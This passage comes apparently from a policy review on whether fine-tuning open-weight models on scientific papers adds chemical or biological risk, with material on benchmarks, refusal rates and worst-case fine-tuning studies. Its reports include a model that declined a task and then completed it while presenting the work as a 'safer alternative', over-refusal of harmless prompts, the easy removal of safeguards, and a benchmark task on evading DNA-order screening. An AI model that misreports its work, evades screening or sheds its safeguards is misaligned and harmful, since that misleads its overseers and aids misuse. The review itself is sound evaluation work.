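The clearest success for specialisation is ether0, the chemistry model described in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. FutureHouse, a research organisation, made it from a general Mistral model by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems built from experimental data. These included predicting the product of a reaction, altering a molecule to make it more soluble and choosing the molecule with a given scent.

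On tasks where the model had to write its own answer, ether0 beat every model FutureHouse tested, both general and chemistry-specific. It also beat four human experts on molecular design, though these contractors could use only drawing software and could not search the internet. The baseline was very low, with DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model of early 2025, solving fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories. ether0 reached 70% accuracy in predicting reactions after training on 46,000 examples, while the Molecular Transformer, an established specialist program, reached 64.1% after nearly 480,000. ether0 had no advantage on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 50.1% against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1.

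This result contradicts the assumption that tests of a base model cover whatever people make from it, because no test of the original Mistral model would have predicted these scores. But ether0 is not evidence that training on papers has the same effect, because FutureHouse trained it on problems with checkable answers and added no further pretraining on chemistry texts. The final stage of training alone took far more computing than the low-rank adaptation that a university group can run on a compact model. It used 384 high-end processors for four days, or about 37,000 processor-hours.

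The gains were also narrow. Every answer ether0 gives is a molecule, a reaction or a choice from a list. FutureHouse does not expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry, which its training largely left out. For some tasks, such as changing solubility, another predictive model scored the answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with its predictions. General models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so ether0's lead over the models of that time is weak evidence that it would lead today.

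In the studies they survey, Ferdinan and colleagues found that small specialised reasoning models often outperform much larger general ones. They suggest that a specialised model can devote its capacity to one field, check its reasoning against definite answers and search within the field's rules. Having definite answers clearly helped ether0. The capacity argument is less convincing for a derived model, which starts with all the general material in its base model. Researchers are also more likely to publish a specialised model when it wins on the task they built it for. The survey therefore shows that specialisation can work on tasks the model's developers choose, but Jeong and colleagues' results show that it often doesn't work on tests chosen by others.

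### Procedures and troubleshooting

An adviser helping someone through a procedure has to adapt general instructions to that person's equipment, ask what happened, and revise the explanation as results come in. Most of the tests above consist of single questions with one right answer, so they measure little of this ability.

The clinical notes in Jeong and colleagues' study come closest because they are records of real patients, not exam questions. When the prompt contained no examples, the medical model Med42-v1-70B won 75% of its comparisons with its base model, Llama-2-70B, on these notes. Clinical-Camel-70B, another medical model with the same base, won 87.5%, and neither lost any. However, both medical models had been trained partly on conversations, while Llama-2-70B had never been trained to follow instructions. On the smaller group of tests that allowed three worked examples, Med42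 still won most of its comparisons, but Clinical-Camel won none. At least for Clinical-Camel, much of the advantage without examples may have come from understanding the task better rather than from greater medical ability.

A correct final answer can also hide poor reasoning. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a medical reasoning model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. A test that scores only final answers would miss those errors, but they matter to a person whose experiment has just failed, who has no answer key and needs a correct explanation. Overconfidence like that found in the medical Llama makes this worse, because the user gets no warning when the advice is bad.

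Specialisation can remove abilities that troubleshooting requires. For example, ether0 lost its ability to converse and its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it a worse assistant in this respect than its base model. FutureHouse also left the use of software tools out of the training, though the base model had learned it.

This evidence does not establish that training on papers leaves procedural ability unchanged. A model could become better at planning an experiment without scoring higher on a medical exam, and testing the base model would not reveal the improvement. Laboratory trials with human participants come closer to answering the question, but each trial tests only particular models with particular people.

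### Training on papers or searching them

Anyone with a collection of papers can train a model on them or let the model search them. Training teaches the model general patterns and may teach it some facts, but the model reproduces those facts imperfectly and usually without a source. Search supplies the exact passage and covers a new paper as soon as someone adds it to the collection.

Retrieval can also fail, because the search may miss the right paper or the paper may be too long for the model to read. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, too few for many of the clinical notes. Wu and colleagues add that models do not reliably follow the documents they receive, particularly when a document conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

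The case for retrieval over fine-tuning is stronger when the task is to look up a specific fact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document that contained the answer. A capable base model given the papers that a derived model was trained on should therefore be able to supply most of the facts that the derived model learned from them.

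When FutureHouse added one piece of labelled information to multiple-choice questions, ether0's accuracy improved, while the scores of general frontier models generally stayed the same or fell slightly. This suggests that, for narrow skills, putting information in a model's prompt does not always replace training on the task. However, the test added only one example, which is much less than a library of papers.

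A fair comparison of the two approaches needs four scores: the base model alone, the base model with retrieval, the derived model alone, and the derived model with retrieval. Studies of fine-tuning usually compare the two models without retrieval. Marginal risk depends more on the scores with retrieval, because a person who has the papers can give them to either model. In the earlier invented example, the base model scored 40 alone and 47 with retrieval, and the derived model scored 48 alone, but its score with retrieval was missing. If that score were 49, training would add only two points beyond retrieval. If it were 56, training would add nine, and the one-point gap between 47 and 48 would understate the benefit of training.

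The second outcome is possible because competence in a field may make a model better at searching. Human experts find answers in their own literature more effectively than outsiders because they know which terms to look for, recognise unreliable papers and notice when a result does not apply to their case. Casper and colleagues consider it intuitive that the same holds for language models, but to their knowledge nobody has tested it directly in large ones. They call for comparing models that lack knowledge of a field with models competent in it on complex real-world tasks, with both able to search.

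Such a test would not settle the question for most derived models. Their base models already know some chemistry and biology, so the difference in competence between the two is much smaller than the one Casper and colleagues have in mind. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at searching. A model that no longer uses tools cannot search at all, and an overconfident one might stop looking too soon. Even if competence helps, the best searcher could still be a large general model with no special training.

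### What papers leave out

One argument for expecting little added risk is that papers leave out much of the practical knowledge a novice lacks, so training a model on them supplies little of what the novice needs. Journals mostly publish experiments that worked. The methods section describes the successful version and omits many of the failed attempts and much of what a student learns by working alongside someone with experience.

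One assumption behind the argument is that a lack of practical knowledge is what holds people back. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the US research organisation RAND, has given some support for this. Guerra said in October 2026 that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway to an attack, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it. But not everyone who might misuse a model is a novice. The argument gives no reassurance about a trained group, which already has much of the practical knowledge and may lack something that is in print, such as results from a neighbouring speciality.

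Models derived by training on "the scientific literature" often learn from more than ordinary research articles, so the phrase is a loose description. The medical models that Jeong and colleagues studied had also trained on clinical guidelines, flashcards and posts from question-and-answer websites, and OpenBioLLM's developers did not disclose their data. An assessor would have to know what a collection contains before relying on what it supposedly omits.

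Another doubtful premise is that a model can learn from papers only what the papers state. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models have a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data. A model might therefore recover a detail from many papers together that no single paper gives. The models tested in *FineTuneBench* could not combine two facts they had memorised, which suggests the opposite, but they had learned at most a few hundred isolated facts. Neither finding shows what happens when a model trains on a million related papers.

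If fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows, as Gekhman and colleagues conclude, the content of the new papers may matter less than what the base model learned in pretraining. General pretraining covers far more than journals, including web pages on which people discuss what went wrong. Training on papers could then make existing practical knowledge easier to draw out without adding any. It could also make that knowledge harder to draw out, since a model trained to write like a journal article may mention failures less often. A direct test would compare how well the base and fine-tuned models diagnose the same problems in harmless experiments.

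The argument from omissions is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting a modest effect on novices, as long as the training data are research articles. It does not apply to narrow scored tasks, where ether0 improved without further training on papers. It also does not show that a fine-tuned model is safe in absolute terms, because the model may retain whatever practical knowledge the base model had.

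### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, and later studies, as evidence that both benign and hostile modifications can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. Tse and colleagues class unintended weakening as an accident, separate from deliberate misuse, and note that common, harmless datasets have caused it. A chemist who fine-tunes a model on abstracts may therefore unknowingly publish a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

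A model can lose the habit of refusing if no training example contains a refusal, because nothing in the training directly preserves that habit. Intensive training can greatly alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, as the loss of ether0's conversational abilities shows.

The size of the effect will vary between models. Five of the ten medical models that Jeong and colleagues compared were built on base models without chat training, so they had no refusal training to lose. BioMedGPT-LM, which was built on a chat model, often refused to answer ordinary questions about clinical notes or produced irrelevant text, perhaps partly because its developers had published too little about how to prompt it. A derived model can thus be unhelpful with legitimate work and still answer requests that its base model would have refused. Results from general instruction data do not show how much refusal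 behavior a model loses after training on medical or chemical papers, so each derived model needs to be measured separately.

A determined misuser gains little when a model accidentally loses its refusals. Guerra said that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested. Someone willing to do that, or to download a copy that someone else has altered, can get an unrestricted version of the base model. In the formula for added risk, this person's baseline therefore already includes a model that does not refuse, so the accidental loss leaves their chance of success almost unchanged.

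A refusal may be enough to deter casual users, so a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses removes a small obstacle for them. This matters little when they would need a laboratory to act on the answer, but refusals also cover subjects in which an answer can do harm without one, such as self-harm or dangerous medical advice.

Refusals matter most when a hospital, university or company hosts the derived model on its own servers and lets others use it through a website. Those users cannot change the weights, so the model's refusals are a barrier, and the host can add filters and monitoring that users cannot switch off. A host that relies on the base developer's published refusal rate may not add those protections. Whoever fine-tunes or hosts a derived model can check for lost refusals by giving the base and derived models the same harmful requests and comparing how often each refuses.

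## What benchmark scores say about a specialised model

To find out what domain fine-tuning has added to a model, evaluators can give the base and fine-tuned models the same test. Several tests of hazardous or practical biological knowledge exist, but evaluators mostly use them to compare the largest models with each other and with human experts. A test that does this well can still be too coarse to distinguish two versions of one small model.

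### What the tests measure

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions written by experts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators widely use WMDP's biology questions as a stand-in for the ability to do harm. LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, measures how useful a model is in biological research, including how well it searches the literature, understands protocols and reads figures. Developers often combine such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one evaluation made up of WMDP, three parts of LAB-Bench and a single-choice set of virology questions.

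The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to laboratory work. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical virology, especially why an experiment went wrong. Its maker, the US biosecurity organisation SecureBio, left out general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. Chan and colleagues report that in the original study, virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% and the best model scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only some of the questions.

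*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, meaning models that can run code and use other software over many steps. It gave eight models three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join, disguising a sequence to evade suppliers' checks, and programming a laboratory robot. Between 9 and 13 biologists with some programming experience also attempted each task, with a limit of five hours per task. The table gives average scores for five of the models. The scores include partial credit and exclude attempts that a model refused.

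| | Weights | Fragment design | Avoiding order checks | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100% (refused at least half) | Refused all | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91% | Refused all | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts | | 33% | 22% | 20% |

The human scores are probably too low. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, whereas their experts had to write code, and some made coding errors. They also note that there is no agreed definition of an expert.

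BioTIER measures how often models refuse prompts, not how capable they are. It has 398 hazardous prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, most of them in May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts but also nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. The most cautious open-weight model, the larger version of gpt-oss, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts, and the least cautious refused 5.6%. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts.

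The refusal rates of closed models can change without notice. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four of them in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A downloaded model's weights stay the same, so its refusal rate changes only if someone modifies the model or the way it runs.

### How far open models trail in biology

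In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, with closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

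A lag measured in months is hard to convert into risk, because models can improve a little or a lot in a few months. The refusal result also depends on the prompts. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks but 33.4% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, so neither figure is a general refusal rate for the model.

Government evaluators have published more about cyber attacks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June and placed its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reached the same conclusion on its own narrow cyber tasks. Two independent evaluators therefore put the lag in cyber at about four months. Their results don't show that the lag is the same in biology, where training data and scoring methods are different.

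These comparisons help set the baseline for someone who can rent servers, but they are of little use for someone with only a laptop, because all the models compared are far larger than the typical derived model.

### Overlap between the papers and the questions

The training data of a model fine-tuned on scientific papers may include the same papers that experts used to write the test questions. Developers commonly remove test questions from training data, but this would not solve the problem, because a paper can contain an answer without any of the question's wording. A higher score on such questions reflects facts the model has learned, but it overstates how much the model would improve on questions drawn from papers outside its training data.

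Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that published material matters. Models did best on fragment design and robot programming, which have public protocols and documentation, and worst on avoiding order checks, which has no published method. Human experts scored about the same on avoiding order checks as on robot programming, so the task was not simply harder for everyone. But with only three tasks, other explanations are possible, and models that had only looked up the documentation might have shown the same pattern.

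An evaluator who knows which papers are in the training collection can test for overlap by comparing the derived model's gain on questions drawn from those papers with its gain on the rest. The evaluator can also write new questions from papers published after the collection was assembled. If the gain disappears on the new questions, the derived model has only learned particular papers, which retrieval could have supplied.

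### Answer format and refusals

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a model to answer in the required form. Some of SecureBio's question-and-answer tests require the model to select every correct option, so a model that usually picks only one fails many questions it partly understands. A few hundred worked examples in any subject could correct this. Fine-tuning can also lower a score by making a model worse at answering in the required form, as happened with some of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested.

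Errors of form affect an automatically marked score more than they affect a user. Liu and colleagues had an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write scripts for a real laboratory robot, while a person passed any error messages back to it. The model usually corrected a mistake at the first attempt, and all three experiments succeeded, which was a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. A benchmark without that feedback understated what the model could do with a person's help.

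Refusals can distort scores even more. In a cybersecurity test described in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of the attempts and solved the rest, for a score of 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero. Ranking models' ability by these scores would put two very capable models near the bottom.

SecureBio deals with this by also calculating scores without the refused questions. On its test of knowledge about high-concern pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the test. The few questions it answered may have been easier than the rest, so leaving out refusals may introduce a new bias by inflating the score. It is also not always clear what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's agent tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then completed part or all of it while presenting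 the work as a safer alternative.

A derived model can score higher than its base model without knowing more, because it refuses fewer questions. Suppose a base model refuses 20% of the questions and gets half of the others right, scoring 40%. Fine-tuning on harmless papers happens to remove the refusals, so the derived model answers every question, still gets half right, and scores 50%. To avoid this error, evaluators can compare the two models only on questions that both answered and report the change in refusals separately.

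BioTIER has the opposite weakness, because its graders count a reply as a refusal if it is empty or gives generic information instead of what the prompt requested. A derived model that has lost its ability to follow instructions could therefore appear more cautious than its base. The graders also do not check accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer counts as a failure to refuse. Someone needs to read a sample of the replies before treating a change in the refusal rate as a change in safety.

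### Scores at the ceiling and the floor

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got full marks on the robot task in every run, so the task can no longer show whether a modified version of either is better. Comparisons with experts are similarly limited, because knowing that a base model and its derivative both outperform experts does not show which of the two is better. AISI reports that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%.

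Small models are more likely to have the reverse problem. If a small model cannot operate software reliably, it will score close to zero on an agent task before and after fine-tuning, regardless of what it has learned about biology. The ether0 chemistry model, which no longer uses tools, would fail ABC-Bench for that reason alone. Tests are most informative for a derived model when its base model scores somewhere in the middle of the range.

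### How small a difference a test can show

Even a well-designed test gives a slightly different score depending on which questions its writers happened to choose. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error from this source is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 50% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions, has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

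SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The narrow margin evidently reflects how much the score varied when SecureBio ran the same 322 questions at least ten times. Repeat runs help estimate the model's score on those questions precisely, but not how it would score on a different set.

If evaluators treat the scores of a base model and a derived model as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. The difference has to reach about 7.7 points before they can distinguish it from noise at the usual 95% confidence level. Many plausible effects of fine-tuning on scientific papers are smaller than that.

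Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one reduces the margin of error. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. If *D* is the share of questions that only one model gets right and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(*D*/*n*) when the models are equally good. The table shows the effect for 322 questions. Its last column gives the true difference that the test would detect in four out of five attempts, which is more useful for planning a study.

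| Questions that only one model gets right | Smallest observed difference distinguishable from noise | True difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as if the models were unrelated | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| 20% | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |

Suppose the two models differ on 64 questions, about 20% of the test. The derived model gets 40 of these right and the base model gets the other 24, so the derived model leads by 16 questions, or 5.0 points, which is just enough to be statistically significant. A fine-tuner who has only the base developer's published average cannot make this comparison and has to use the 7.7-point threshold, so it is worth rerunning the base model.

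One-point differences are still too small to confirm. In the earlier invented example, the base model with retrieval scored 47 and the derived model 48. Even if one model was right and the other wrong on only 10% of the questions, it would take nearly 4,000 questions to confirm that gap.

An average can also hide a large gain in one subfield. The same invented model scored 25 points higher than its base on a narrow task. If that task made up 32 of the 322 questions, the eight additional correct answers would raise the total by only 2.5 points, too little to notice. An evaluator who scored those 32 questions separately could just about detect the gain. But an evaluator who searches ten subfields for a difference has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one by luck, and so should name the subfields of concern before seeing the results.

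A derived model trained only on text cannot read the images in VCT, so it has to be tested on the text-only version, which has fewer questions and therefore a wider margin of error.

### The shortage of chemistry tests

Most of these tests would not detect a change in a model's chemistry ability. VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench are about biology, as are the other knowledge tests that SecureBio used on GPT-5.5. BioTIER includes toxins, but most of its categories are living organisms or viruses. WMDP has a smaller chemistry section, but it is multiple-choice, the format furthest from practical work. AISI's comparison with experts covers both sciences, but its headline figure combines them.

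VCT measures whether a model can work out why a virology experiment failed, but none of these tests measures the same ability in chemistry. FutureHouse's tests for ether0 are demanding, but they measure whether a model can name the right molecule, not whether it can help someone in a laboratory. A group that fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers and then runs the standard hazard tests will mostly learn whether the model's performance on biology has changed.

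The group could write its own harmless troubleshooting questions, but a small set would leave a wide margin of error. If two models answer 100 questions and only one of them is right on 20, the smallest distinguishable difference between their scores is 8.8 points. Laboratories working on similar models would do better to pool their questions.

### Whether a low score can rule out risk

Critics doubt that any of these scores measures the risk of an attack. Ho and Berg raised the issue in the title of a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Chan and colleagues caution that good benchmark results do not establish that a model can support an experiment from start to finish, and that results from written tests, computer tasks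 and laboratory trials should not be compared directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete most of ABC-Bench by writing code, and that the benchmark's three tasks cover only part of the path to harm. The formula for added risk depends on a person's chance of success with and without the model, which a test taken by the model alone does not measure.

Evaluators can accept all this and still defend the tests. A high score may not prove that a model is dangerous, but a model that clearly lacks an ability cannot contribute much to a task that requires it. Tests are also cheap enough to run on every release. Marshall and colleagues describe trials with human participants as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that such trials cannot replace tests of the model.

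The defence is sound if the test covers an ability the attacker needs and the evaluators have got the best performance they can from the model. That means no refusals, the right answer format and access to useful tools. Evaluators should also judge by the upper end of the margin of error. If a derived model scores one point above its base and the margin is 4.9 points, the result is compatible with a gain of 5.9 points.

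Low benchmark scores can no longer offer much reassurance about the most capable open-weight models, since Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 already outscore the average human expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks. They may still do so for a model with 8 billion parameters. But if nobody has tested the derived model, the only low score available is the base model's, which is reassuring only if the extra training could not have raised it much. That is a reasonable assumption for recall of medical facts but, as ether0 showed, not for narrow tasks. The developer of a base model could account for more of the possible effects of further training by testing a version fine-tuned to score as high as possible.

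Otherwise, someone has to test the derived model, and not everyone who makes one can run the most relevant tests. Liu and colleagues, for good reason, withhold the prompt for the task on avoiding order checks. WMDP is public, so a university group can easily get it, but it measures recall, which fine-tuning on papers seems to change least.

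## Worst-case fine-tuning as an upper bound

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a private copy of a model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field, then tests that copy before publishing the model's weights. If the copy stays below the developer's danger threshold, any model that outsiders later make from the same weights should too, as long as they are no better at fine-tuning than the developer. The method is appealing because one test before release could cover thousands of derived models, including those whose makers never test anything.

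Calling the result an upper bound is a little generous. A developer who trains a model to a score of 60 has shown that 60 is possible but has not shown that 61 is impossible. Let *M* be the score the developer measured, *g* the amount by which the best later derived model exceeds it, and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The release is safe in this respect if

*M* + *g* < *T*

The experiment measures only *M*. Everything else depends on assumptions about *g*, and on somebody having fixed *T* in advance.

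### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues introduced the method for OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025. They asked how capable the model was compared with existing ones, and how far its scores could rise with stronger training once the weights were public. They trained only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this adversary, they used the in-house system that trains OpenAI's reasoning models.

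OpenAI's High threshold applies to models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High and had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. A score below o3's was therefore evidence that gpt-oss was also below the threshold.

On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned copy scored one point higher than o3 on the test of practical knowledge that rarely gets written down, and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below the human expert baseline even after training aimed at that skill.

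The trained copy was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, came slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on protocol mistakes, and was within noise of the other three open models on long written answers. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, a new test that OpenAI based on procedures its experts had used and that could not be found online.

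Some of the improvement came from the model becoming willing to answer. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to answer, while the trained copy outscored the experts' 20%. Wallace and colleagues also reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers can separate gains in willingness from gains in ability. Having many copies answer each question and taking the most common answer didn't raise the biology scores, which is mild evidence that the researchers were near the limit of what their methods could get from the weights.

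OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded from this work that gpt-oss had not reached the High level for biological and chemical risk. All eight tests were about biology, so the evidence for the chemical part of that conclusion is much weaker.

### Which way the unequal training leans

OpenAI's decision not to train the rival open models made gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger. Suppose, hypothetically, that gpt-oss scores 50 as released and 58 after training, while a rival scores 54 as released and would score 60 after the same training. OpenAI would report that gpt-oss leads by 4 points, but someone able to train either model would score 2 points higher with the rival. The error equals the rival's untested gain from training, which is 6 points here.

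The comparison was biased towards finding that gpt-oss added something, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. OpenAI reports that on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned copy without any extra training. On TroubleshootingBench, however, the original gpt-oss was already significantly ahead of the other open models, so unequal training can't explain the whole lead, though unequal access to tools might explain some of it.

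The omission matters more for other purposes. For example, a health ministry that wants to know what people can do with all open models in circulation needs the rival's trained score of 60, which nobody measured.

Developers can make the comparison look more even by training neither model. In the invented case, gpt-oss would be 4 points behind with both models as released, but only 2 points behind after training. With other numbers the error could go the other way, since it depends on which model gains more from training. Because the direction of the bias is unknown, this comparison is less informative than OpenAI's lopsided one.

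### METR's review

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before gpt-oss was released and published its account that October. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a description of the training tasks, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to the confidential draft, and left its conclusions unchanged.

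METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. o3 had outscored the experts on all four of OpenAI's biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so this test could largely decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' abilities. OpenAI fixed it, reran every model, and added training for the skill it measures. OpenAI also set out the adversary's assumed resources and reported how much of a low score came from refusals, among other changes.

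OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent item. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI publicly answered that it decides by a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally beforehand, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far *M* was from *T*, although they can compare *M* with the scores of other models.

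OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven suggestions for improving the model's performance, but only two of its six for further tests. The review did more to raise confidence in the training than to widen the range of skills tested.

METR also mentions in a footnote that OpenAI's assumptions left out the case where a biology start-up does major retraining of gpt-oss and releases the new weights for others to build on. This case was outside the scope of METR's review. Wallace and colleagues do recognise that harmless training in general science could increase hazardous ability as a by-product. The resources they assumed cover a university group with a modest budget but may not cover a well-funded company, which is more likely to make a derived model that matters.

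### How later developers used the method

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports that it fine-tuned versions of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests. It concludes that these versions provided no new uplift and stayed comparable to existing open models, but it gives no scores. Although the company describes the study as a way to find worst-case capabilities, it mentions no training in biology or chemistry, so the study shows what Inkling can already do once trained to comply.

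The test is still useful for one of the worries about derived models, because a chemist who accidentally weakens Inkling's refusals produces something close to what Thinking Machines tested. It is less useful for a model that a chemist has given a new skill. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents and is hard to reach by general reasoning. If so, a model's behaviour without refusals is a poor guide to its behaviour after training on more documents, which is a reason to test specialised versions as well.

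Reflection AI tested Beam with its refusals intact and compared it with 12 other open models. The table gives the main biology and chemistry results. The first four tests cover knowledge and troubleshooting, the next two come from ABC-Bench, and the last is multiple-choice.

| Test | Beam | Best other open model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
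| Virology (VCT, text only) | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) |
| Fragment design | 82.1% | 100% (three models) |
| Avoiding order checks | 27.9% | 46.2% (Kimi K3) |
| Chemistry (WMDP) | 62.4% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) |

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as Limited, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The scores support this rating for Beam as released. Its first place on the human pathogens test means little, because the test has 100 questions and only one point separates the top five models.

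The table is less reassuring about models derived from Beam. In chemistry, a derived model would have to gain nearly 16 points from fine-tuning to match GLM-5.3. On human pathogens there is no such margin, so a derived model that gained a few points would score higher than every model in the comparison, unless the others were fine-tuned too.

The company did test Beam's safeguards. The security firm Gray Swan attacked the model with up to 200 prompts per scenario, and the safeguards failed in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios. In a planning trial, 20 novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, and the median score was zero in both groups. Neither test changed the model's weights, so neither sets an upper bound on what someone could achieve by fine-tuning it.

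Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters to three other open models, one of them 15 times its size. Meta's model scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, against 83.2% to 86.4% for the others, and 64.6% on the chemistry questions, against 65.9% to 76.5%. It came second of the four at finding mistakes in biological protocols, but scored only 17.7%. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add chemical or biological risk.

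Code World Model's specialisation in code has not made it unusually strong in biology compared with the rival models Meta tested. But measuring the effect of specialisation would require comparing it with a similar model that lacks it.

Meta left out worst-case fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It says it intends to explore the method in future evaluations. The assumption does not matter for derived models, because a malicious user can download a model published by an expert who had no bad intentions.

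The three developers that specified an adversary made very different assumptions. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with millions of dollars, Thinking Machines assumed someone who removes refusals, and Meta assumed someone who cannot train models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that evaluators should specify such assumptions before they test, and proposes six attributes to describe, including technical sophistication, financial capacity and time horizon. Specifying these would make the three assessments easier to compare. But all six describe the attacker, and whoever made a derived model may already have supplied the skill and money that the attacker lacks.

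Most developers do less than any of these. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. For RAND, they reviewed the 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria of their own. One family met all four and most met none. This makes it unsafe to assume that any given base has been tested well, but it doesn't show what share of derived models have a well-tested base, because the review counted families rather than downloads.

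### From the base model to a model trained on papers

Suppose a base developer has done the test properly and a university group later fine-tunes the model on chemistry papers. The group can claim that the developer's result covers its own model only if five premises hold, about data, skill, methods, tests and comparison models. The bound must also apply to the weights the group started from. OpenAI's study covers models derived from gpt-oss-120b and, with a little more trust, those derived from the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It doesn't cover models derived from Llama or Mistral, which include BioMistral and most of the older scientific models.

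#### The evaluators' data were at least as good
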